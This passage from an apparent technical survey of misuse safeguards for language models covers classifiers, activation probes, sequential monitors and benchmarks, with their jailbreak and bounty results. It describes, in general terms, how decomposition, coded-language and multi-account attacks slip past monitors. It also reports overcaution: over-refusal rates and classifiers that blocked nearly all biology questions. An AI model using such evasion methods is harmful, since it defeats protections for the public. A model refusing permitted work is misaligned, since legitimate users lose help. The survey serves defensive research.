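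Over-refusal is the largest drawback for a public service. The rates of 50% and more come from deliberately alarming questions, but even on VLGuard's own harmless queries, which are closer to normal use, the share refused rose from 0.4% to between 2.7% and 4.5% after supervised training. With RMU it was 1.3%. All of these exceed the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifier. The operator of a guard could respond by moving a threshold, but a developer whose model refuses too much has to change *γ* or the data, retrain the model and repeat every safety test, since the new model may no longer refuse some of the harmful requests it learned to refuse in the first round.

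## Checking the reply together with the request

If a harmful request gets past the input checks and the model doesn't refuse it, a guard can still stop the reply. However well a prompt hides a request, the model has to work out what the request is before it can answer, and traces of that work often appear in what it writes. Anthropic protects its Claude models with guards that use these traces, called Constitutional Classifiers, and has published detailed tests of them.

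### Why two separate checks miss a disguised exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which used an input classifier to judge the prompt and an output classifier to judge the reply without the prompt. Both learned from examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and replies for each category, and the researchers translated them, paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks to add variety.

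A reconstruction attack gets past the input classifier because it splits up the request. To find the question about baking bread in the earlier example, the classifier would have to solve a puzzle meant for a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the attack often becomes detectable once the larger model has solved the puzzle and starts to write, because the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block.

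The output classifier misses coded language, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, because it doesn't receive the prompt that set up the code. Some disguised replies can be decoded without the prompt, such as those in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen coded replies and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. But an attacker can scatter the definition of the code through the prompt too, and then both classifiers may fail on the same exchange.

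### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. It stores its computation for the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training. It is the researchers' input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, with the reply added to its input. It used 50% more computing than the older pair, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

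To compare the two systems, the researchers paid outsiders to break them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 during the project. The outsiders tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. All eight test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on at least six questions) in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries. But the counts are so small that if the two systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt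 that this mattered much.

The most damaging attacks add a little support for the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The people who found these four estimated that they took an average of 27 hours each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did as well, and it took 100 hours.

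### Stopping a reply that the user is already reading

Chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it, so a guard has to flag a harmful reply before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, whether the finished reply would be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply.

If a classifier checks a reply while it is being displayed, the user may already have read the harmful part by the time it is flagged. A service can prevent this by holding back each batch of text until the classifier approves it, but this delays the reply. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier checks 25 at a time (both invented figures), the first words appear about half a second late, plus the time for the check. The service can avoid the delay by showing text immediately and withdrawing it if it is flagged,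 but by then a user may have copied it, and a program connected to the model will have stored it. A false alarm is also more annoying halfway through an answer than at the start.

Errors in the software around a good classifier can let jailbreaks through. In tests of the first version, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that delivered up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and recommend testing the complete service as well as the classifier.

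Text produced before a flag also complicates the measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on stored attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate (ASR), since a flag near the end of a harmful answer prevents very little.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the larger classifier

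Since most exchanges are harmless, the researchers next built a cascade. A small classifier judged every exchange and passed suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The larger one, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, made the decision.

The first stage was about a third of the size of the second and used about a third as much compute per exchange. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first adds 0.33 units to every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.1 because it runs on a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so further savings had to come mainly from reducing its compute.

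The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. The new version of the larger classifier, run more efficiently, would have cut computing threefold by itself, so the cascade design contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

An attack that the first stage of a cascade misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, but a new kind of attack might still pass. In the bounty programme, participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. These took 33 hours on average to find, and none got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

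Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper mentions this only in a footnote, but it limits the conclusions that the bounty results can support. Those results show what a large group of paid participants found under the programme's rules, which was less than better-equipped attackers found.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that detects sensitive topics, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. A topic detector seems harder to fool with an innocent tone, but it must also send harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

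### Reading the model's own activations

The first stage adds almost no computation because it reuses what the protected model computes anyway. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to give a score for harmfulness. The activations already reflect the prompt and the reply so far, so the probe doesn't have to process the exchange separately.

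A single token can produce a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here *ψ<sub>t</sub>* contains the activations at token *t* from all layers, *W* and *b* are the learned weights and offset, and *M* is the number of tokens in the window. The function *σ* turns the average into a probability. The best window was about 16 tokens long.

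Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average score of −3.4 gives 3%. If all 16 tokens score +2, the probability is 88%. A steady moderate signal therefore counts for more than one spike. In deployment, the software uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

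Training had another difficulty. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. Suppose two replies share the same opening, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. With ordinary training, the best prediction for the shared opening is 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

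With *τ* = 1, the value they used, a token whose average score is −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token at +2. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the reply. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe on their own, and using both worked best.

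Probes need very little computation. The researchers estimate that running a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On roughly 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the attack success rate (ASR) against the probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the cascade's small first stage and almost as well as the larger classifier. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though all three had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Ordinary conversations contain little advanced science, so a builder who sets a threshold on them could unknowingly make a tool that frustrates scientists.

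The probe worked best when combined with the larger classifier. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than averaging those of two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its replies. That is plausible, but stored attacks can't test it, because nobody can adapt a stored attack to the probe.

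### Results for the final system

The final system combines the probe with the larger classifier. The probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic. For those, the system computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and refuses if the result is too high. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

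| System | Computing, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank it above the cascade, whose rate would produce 1.7 on average over the same number of attempts. The evidence for judging prompt and reply together is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

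That calculation assumes the tests were equally hard, which wasn't quite true. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than the counts suggest.

The savings in computing are much clearer. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier does. The first version's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The final system uses 3.5% as much as those classifiers, so it adds about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%.

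The improvement in refusals is smaller than the usual comparison implies. The 0.38% refusal rate comes from the first version as Sharma and colleagues built it. The rebuilt version in the table refused 0.073%, and the final system's 0.05% is slightly higher than the rates of the two systems before it. These figures come from different periods and different protected models. The 0.05% comes from a trial run in December 2025, in which the final system scored real traffic.

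### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising the requests lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The questions have four options, so the first score is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the second disguise left the model with much of its ability. Neither disguise used a code that a reader would need the prompt to understand, so these scores don't measure how much accuracy an attacker loses with the "food flavorings" kind of disguise. That loss may well be smaller, because swapping a few names seems easier for a model than writing every letter in a cipher.

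The vulnerability counts already reflect some of this loss, because an answer counted only if it earned at least half the marks of one given without safeguards. Anthropic also includes the loss in a draft scale, published in 2026, for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, the jailbreak scores lower on how much it adds.

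Unreliable answers give less protection when the attacker can check them. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert can't verify scientific instructions and so needs reliable ones. But an attacker can often run code and ask again if it fails.

### Whether the design covers images

Cunningham and colleagues report no tests with images, so their results may not hold for attacks that put text in an image or split a request between text and images. The probe may adapt to images more easily because it uses the protected model's activations, which contain whatever that model has extracted from a picture. But a probe trained on text exchanges may fail to recognise the same harm in a picture, just as refusals learned from text often fail on images.

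The second-stage classifier is a separate model, so it has to receive the picture as well as the typed words and the reply. The words and the reply are often enough for a text-in-image attack, because the reply reveals the subject. In the alarm panel example, a reply that names the panel and explains how to disable it would look suspicious, but without the picture the classifier couldn't tell whether it showed the user's own panel with a service notice on it or a stranger's hallway.

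Anthropic says the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they also cover text that the user didn't type. They would protect against a harmful picture only if they can interpret pictures and have been trained on harmful ones.

### Later results on newer Claude models

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack relied only on knowing whether each input was blocked.

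Anthropic then extended the design to cyberattacks. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a general-access version of its most capable model at the time. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a probe again screens all traffic and a trained classifier judges what the probe flags. A flag has milder consequences than before. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Programs that call the model directly receive a refusal by default.

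The test results again depended on what the attackers could do. In a public bounty on Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. UK AISI used manual and automated methods on Fable 5 itself and got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. About two days later, its attack sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it through a long one. The institute warned that these results were interim and did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

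Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could split a task into smaller pieces and backtrack when blocked. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. In a longer test of building software exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. This delay matters for monitors that follow a whole conversation.

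Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, and that a retrained classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

False alarms were a much bigger problem for Fable 5 than the 0.05% rate on Sonnet 4.5 would suggest, because Anthropic set the classifiers to block far more, including many probably harmless requests in what it calls a "safety margin". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable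 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier. By August, these changes had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. The safety margin is still wide. The classifiers divert so many questions from professional biologists and drug developers that Anthropic still advises these users against using Fable models, including the newer Fable 5.2.

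## Following a conversation to find a harmful goal split into steps

An exchange classifier stops harmful replies, but a decomposition attack can succeed without any single reply being harmful. If the attacker sends all the steps in one conversation, though, a guard that reads the whole conversation may be able to detect the harmful goal. A guard that repeats this check after every step is called a sequential monitor.

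### How a sequential monitor works

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, proposed the version that later studies use for comparison. It runs outside the protected model:

1. The user sends a request.
2. The software adds the request to a list of all those in the conversation so far.
3. A small language model reads the list and estimates the probability that the requests together serve a harmful goal.
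4. If the probability reaches a threshold, the service stops the conversation. Otherwise the protected model carries out the request, and the monitor waits for the next one.

Rereading everything is different from scoring each message and adding up the scores. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a monitor that keeps a running total:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

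The total *G* starts at zero. The score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is positive if message *i* looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary use, and negative otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold. If every step of an attack looks harmless, every score is negative and the total stays at zero. On six open models, this monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, even though the attackers did not try to evade it. Averaging the scores has the same weakness, and *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found averaging "insufficient by construction". A model that rereads the messages can notice a connection between two steps that each look harmless.

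### The DecomposedHarm results

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested their monitor on DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 question-answering, image-generation and agent tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. On GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average. A small monitor with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the attacker mixed in many unrelated tasks and used automated tools to improve the attack. The researchers conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

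That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that a flag counts as a success if it comes at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the first request therefore earns full credit, even if a user with no harmful goal could have made the same request.

The individual steps may also be easier to recognise as harmful than they should be. Pramod and colleagues had a language model play an agent carrying out the DecomposedHarm agent tasks, then gave a monitor one agent message at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The monitor still had an AUROC of 0.90. If every step were harmless in isolation, a monitor with no history should do little better than guessing.

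### DecompBench, where the steps reveal less

Kothamasu and colleagues designed DecompBench, a set of 253 agent tasks, so that the individual steps would reveal as little as possible. They began with 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and 101 handwritten attack outlines that specify which step depends on which. Software turned these into full tasks, and a language model then split each task into three to nine subtasks, keeping each harmful value apart from the operation that uses it. Guard models judged nearly all the subtasks benign. The researchers checked this against human labels on a sample of 150 and found 95–99% agreement.

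Six of the seven agents tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into subtasks, these agents refused at least one step in only 6–17% of tasks, and the share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to 43–68%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form.

When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake in the work. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of these failures. More capable agents might therefore complete more attacks, but so far GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because the larger models overthought the tasks.

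The agents had little chance of recognising the harmful goal, because Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every subtask. They tested no external defences, so DecompBench doesn't show how well a sequential monitor would handle such well-disguised steps. The monitor would probably need to read files as well as the user's requests, because values often pass from one subtask to the next through a file, and the requests include only the file's name.

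### The harm window

A count of flagged conversations doesn't show whether the flags came in time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks spread over several messages, recommends that monitors also report the earliest point at which the harmful aim can be identified. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built a benchmark around this kind of timing. It has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work:

- 1,165 come from DecomposedHarm, about half of them harmful.
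- 582 repeat the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 follow a harmful transcript up to some point, where the agent refuses to continue.
- 2,828 contain injected instructions, which the agent obeys in about two-thirds of cases.

An open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its tool calls, so no harmful action really took place.

For each harmful transcript, the benchmark defines a **harm window**:

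$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}]$$

*E* is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action. *O*<sub>exec</sub> is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between these two points, inclusive.

One transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. The user tries to steal a fictional company's financial data in steps and makes unrelated requests between them.

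| Message | What the agent does | Timing of a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts looking up public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email asking employees for their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | In time; the window opens |
| 32 | Sends it | In time |
| 41–44 | Collects the passwords from the replies | In time |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | In time |
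| 67 | Announces that it will send the stolen data to the attacker | In time |
| 68 | Sends the data | In time; the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

This window is 44 messages long, while the median for decomposition attacks is 10. A weakness of the measure is that it gives the same credit for a flag at message 67 as for one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has stolen passwords and used them to break into an account.

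### Why good monitors flag at the wrong time

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups, of which 14 used language models with different prompts and inputs and three used guard models. The table shows how five of the prompted monitors, all using Gemma 4, performed on decomposition attacks. Each was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The fourth column uses whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test data. For the last column, the researchers set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, as a real service would have to, and the false positive rate was 8–13%.

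| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message; that action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; combined intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotes from the conversation; the agent's conduct | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |
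| User requests and tool results; combined intent | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 3% |

The last row uses the simplest prompt from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. With a preset threshold, its first flag fell in the window in only 3% of harmful transcripts, although it flagged 94% of them at some point.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag transcripts at the wrong time, because the AUC uses only the highest score in each transcript. A monitor that gave every harmful transcript the top score at message 1, and every harmless one a low score throughout, would have a perfect AUC and no flags in the window. In these tests, nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and no more than 3% of harmful transcripts had a late first flag.

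Many of the early flags would still be useful, since they would stop the agent just before it acts. The monitor that judges combined intent often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message before the window opens. Shifting these flags to the agent's next message raises the monitor's best share in the window from 17% to 41%.

Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or forging a document. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis. The labels are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the message where each window starts, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 transcripts it was given.

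The low timing scores therefore don't mean that the monitors let most attacks through. The greater worry is false alarms, because innocent users also draft emails and look people up. The benchmark's harmless transcripts come from ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would stop someone whose legitimate work resembles preparation for an attack.

The allowed false positive rate of 10% per conversation is high even on ordinary tasks. With about seven requests per conversation, it corresponds to about 1.5% per request if errors are independent, which is 15 times the 0.1% that a large service might accept. Raising the threshold can't always lower the rate enough, because the monitors give some harmless transcripts the highest possible score. When the three main Gemma monitors were each tested on two kinds of attack, five of the six tests had no usable threshold at a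 limit of 2%.

### What the monitor should read

Reading the whole conversation detects decomposition attacks modestly better than reading one message at a time. It raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 on the nine models that Pramod and colleagues tested both ways. The gain would probably be larger on DecompBench, where single steps reveal less.

Mixing in unrelated requests did little to hide the attacks. With Gemma as the monitor, it changed the AUC by at most 0.012 and lowered the share of attacks flagged by 1 to 5 percentage points. This supports the similar finding by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues.

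The monitor with the best timing uses two model calls. The first reads the conversation and picks out at least five quotes that bear on how suspicious the agent's behaviour is. The second judges only those quotes and the user's first request. This may help by keeping routine messages from affecting the second call's judgment, but the second call can't use evidence that the first left out.

For agents, judging actions is safer than judging requests. On decomposition attacks, the two approaches had almost the same AUC, 0.95 for judging the agent's latest action and 0.96 for judging the combined intent of the conversation. On injected instructions, the action monitor reached 0.985 and the intent monitor 0.52, which is close to guessing. Every injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, so a monitor that looks for bad intent anywhere in the text finds it whether the agent follows the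 instruction or ignores it.

The intent monitor also tends to give refusals high scores for malicious intent. When the agent declined to continue because the steps looked like fraud, most models running this monitor scored the refusal 8 to 9.3 out of 10, apparently treating the agent's explanation as further evidence against the conversation. The action monitors almost never flagged the refusal, but they had usually flagged 28–48% of these transcripts at an earlier step, before the agent had done anything harmful.

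Checking only some of the steps would save computation, but the monitor can't raise an alarm between checks. In 40% of the labelled decomposition transcripts, the first harmful commitment is also the commitment to the final goal. The window for catching it is then usually just an announcement and a tool call. A monitor that checked every tenth message would miss most windows that short, unless it had already detected signs of harm during the preparation. It may be better to check before every action that the service can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, and less often in between.

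The same approach can work for images made step by step. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied users who lead an image generator through a hateful story in which each panel looks innocent. Before the generator made each new image, a monitor checked all the user's inputs so far. It caught most of the stories and raised very few false alarms, including when users supplied their own images. The other monitors described here take only text as input, so a service that accepts images would have to adapt them to take the images too, or at least give them transcripts and descriptions.

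### TurnGate and the reply that completes the harm

A monitor that sees only requests can only predict what the user will receive. The same question could get harmless general advice or the last detail needed to cause harm. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built TurnGate, a monitor that reads the earlier conversation, the new request and the proposed reply, then either delivers the reply or replaces it with a refusal.

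Its target is the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is everything the monitor can read at turn *t*, including the pending reply, and *g* is the goal. The function Suff is 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*. In a harmless conversation Suff is never 1, so *t\** is infinite.

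To get examples, Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker that splits a goal into questions, reads each answer and changes its plan when a line of questioning fails. A judge model, which was given the goal, marked the turn at which the answers became sufficient to carry it out. They made 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, and 8,000 harmless ones that use the same technical vocabulary for legitimate purposes. TurnGate is not given the goal and has to infer the danger from the conversation.

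The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on timing. The reward rises when the model lets early replies through or blocks at *t\**, and falls when it misses *t\** or blocks a harmless dialogue. The penalty for blocking a harmful dialogue too soon can shrink as the block gets closer to *t\**.

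The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns divide up the harmful dialogues.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues blocked | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at *t\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 on a summary | 1.7 | 99.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, requests only | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.2, requests and replies | 17.4 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
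| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

The third row shows a sequential monitor of the kind Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed. It uses a much stronger model than their lightweight version, yet it missed 41% of the attacks and blocked 35% of the harmless dialogues. Decomposition attacks look much harder to defend against when the harmless conversations resemble them.

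TurnGate blocked fewer than half as many harmless dialogues and missed fewer than half as many attacks. But the comparison can't show how much of this advantage comes from reading the replies. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it had the replies, although it also blocked fewer harmless dialogues, so TurnGate's training must account for much of the advantage. Giving guards a summary of the dialogue didn't help either. Llama Guard missed almost all the attacks, and Qwen3Guard did slightly worse than with the dialogue itself.

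TurnGate also often blocks too early. Reinforcement learning cut its misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points came from blocking too early and only 7 from blocking at the right turn. In one dialogue, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking, the family networks behind it and gaps in border enforcement. TurnGate let all three replies through, while three other monitors each blocked a different one. But Shen and colleagues chose this example, and across the whole test TurnGate blocked one in six harmless dialogues.

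It also does worse on subjects outside its training. A version trained on cybersecurity missed 41% of chemistry attacks and blocked 26% of harmless chemistry dialogues, while a version trained on chemistry missed 12% and blocked 3%. A builder would therefore need training examples for each dangerous subject the service has to cover.

A live attacker is harder to stop than a recorded attack. In a small test by Pramod and colleagues, a language model reworded transcripts that a monitor had caught, but it couldn't change the agent's actions. It got at most 5 of 40 past the monitor. The attacker that Shen and colleagues used against TurnGate could ask new questions after every block. It succeeded on 26% of goals within five attempts, the smallest budget tested, and on almost 68% within 25. TurnGate still had the lowest attack success rate of the defences in that test. An attacker can also change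 accounts, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that TurnGate and similar monitors do well only when they see the whole shared history.

### The cost of rereading and of badly timed flags

A monitor that rereads everything after each message processes the first message many times. If a conversation has *N* messages of *ℓ* tokens each, the total is

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{\ell N (N+1)}{2}$$

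If each message has 200 tokens (an assumed length), a 30-message conversation contains 6,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 93,000 because it rereads the history after each message. For 300 messages, it reads about 9 million, almost a hundred times as many for a conversation ten times as long. Checking only after the agent's messages reduces the total. Storing the computation for earlier messages, as the exchange classifier does for the prompt, also reduces it but takes memory for every open conversation. Picking out quotes doesn't avoid the rereading, because the first of the two calls still reads the full history.

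Small models make monitoring cheaper. In the Oxford tests, monitors that read the whole conversation still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposition attacks when they used a model with only 2 billion parameters. Asking the monitor to reason step by step was not worth the cost. With Gemma, it multiplied the length of the monitor's output by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUC.

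TurnGate adds a different delay because it needs the complete reply, so the service can't show text to the user as the model writes it. Shen and colleagues call TurnGate's processing time per turn negligible.

Early flags disrupt legitimate users the most, particularly in long tasks. A monitor that stops an agent halfway through repairing a database may leave the database worse than before. If a flag is doubtful, the service could pause the next risky action and have a slower guard or a person review it, which would do less damage than ending the session. But needless flags would take up reviewers' limited time.

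A flag raised late in a conversation can help to identify an attacker, but it can't undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or answering a question. The number of conversations flagged doesn't show how late the flags came. In Anthropic's long exploit-building test of Fable 5, the classifiers flagged almost every run, but only after many turns. Whether that was soon enough depends on how much of each exploit the model had finished by then.

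## Detecting attacks spread over many accounts

A monitor that keeps a separate history for each account has no history to use when an attacker opens a new one. A monitor that follows a single conversation retains even less, because its history ends with the conversation. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) observes that the security of AI agents "still resets to zero every session".

A record for each account can at least reveal an attack split across conversations. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had experts list the components of known attacks, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks the components they contain. Software adds these to the account's record and flags the account once the record contains a set fraction of any one attack's components. Repeated or harmless sessions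 add nothing to the record. In a test with 336 scenarios, this method caught 75% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session alone caught 45%. About 95% of the flags were correct with either method. However, Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one user ID, and acknowledge that spreading the work over several accounts would be a straightforward way around the defence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, to improve their own models, three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods.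 It could also draw on tens of thousands of similar prompts. A decomposition attack leaves far less evidence, since it may consist of a handful of requests that don't resemble each other.

### TwinGate compares each request with all earlier traffic

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the service has no reliable information about who sent a request. The defence therefore has to recognise related requests from their text alone. Ordinary text encoders are poor at this because they give texts similar vectors when their subjects are similar. A question about wiring and a question about fertiliser can serve the same harmful aim, but their vectors are far apart.

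TwinGate therefore uses two encoders. One is an ordinary encoder, which the researchers leave unchanged ("frozen"). They train the other to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful aim. For each harmful request *i* in a batch of training examples, the loss is

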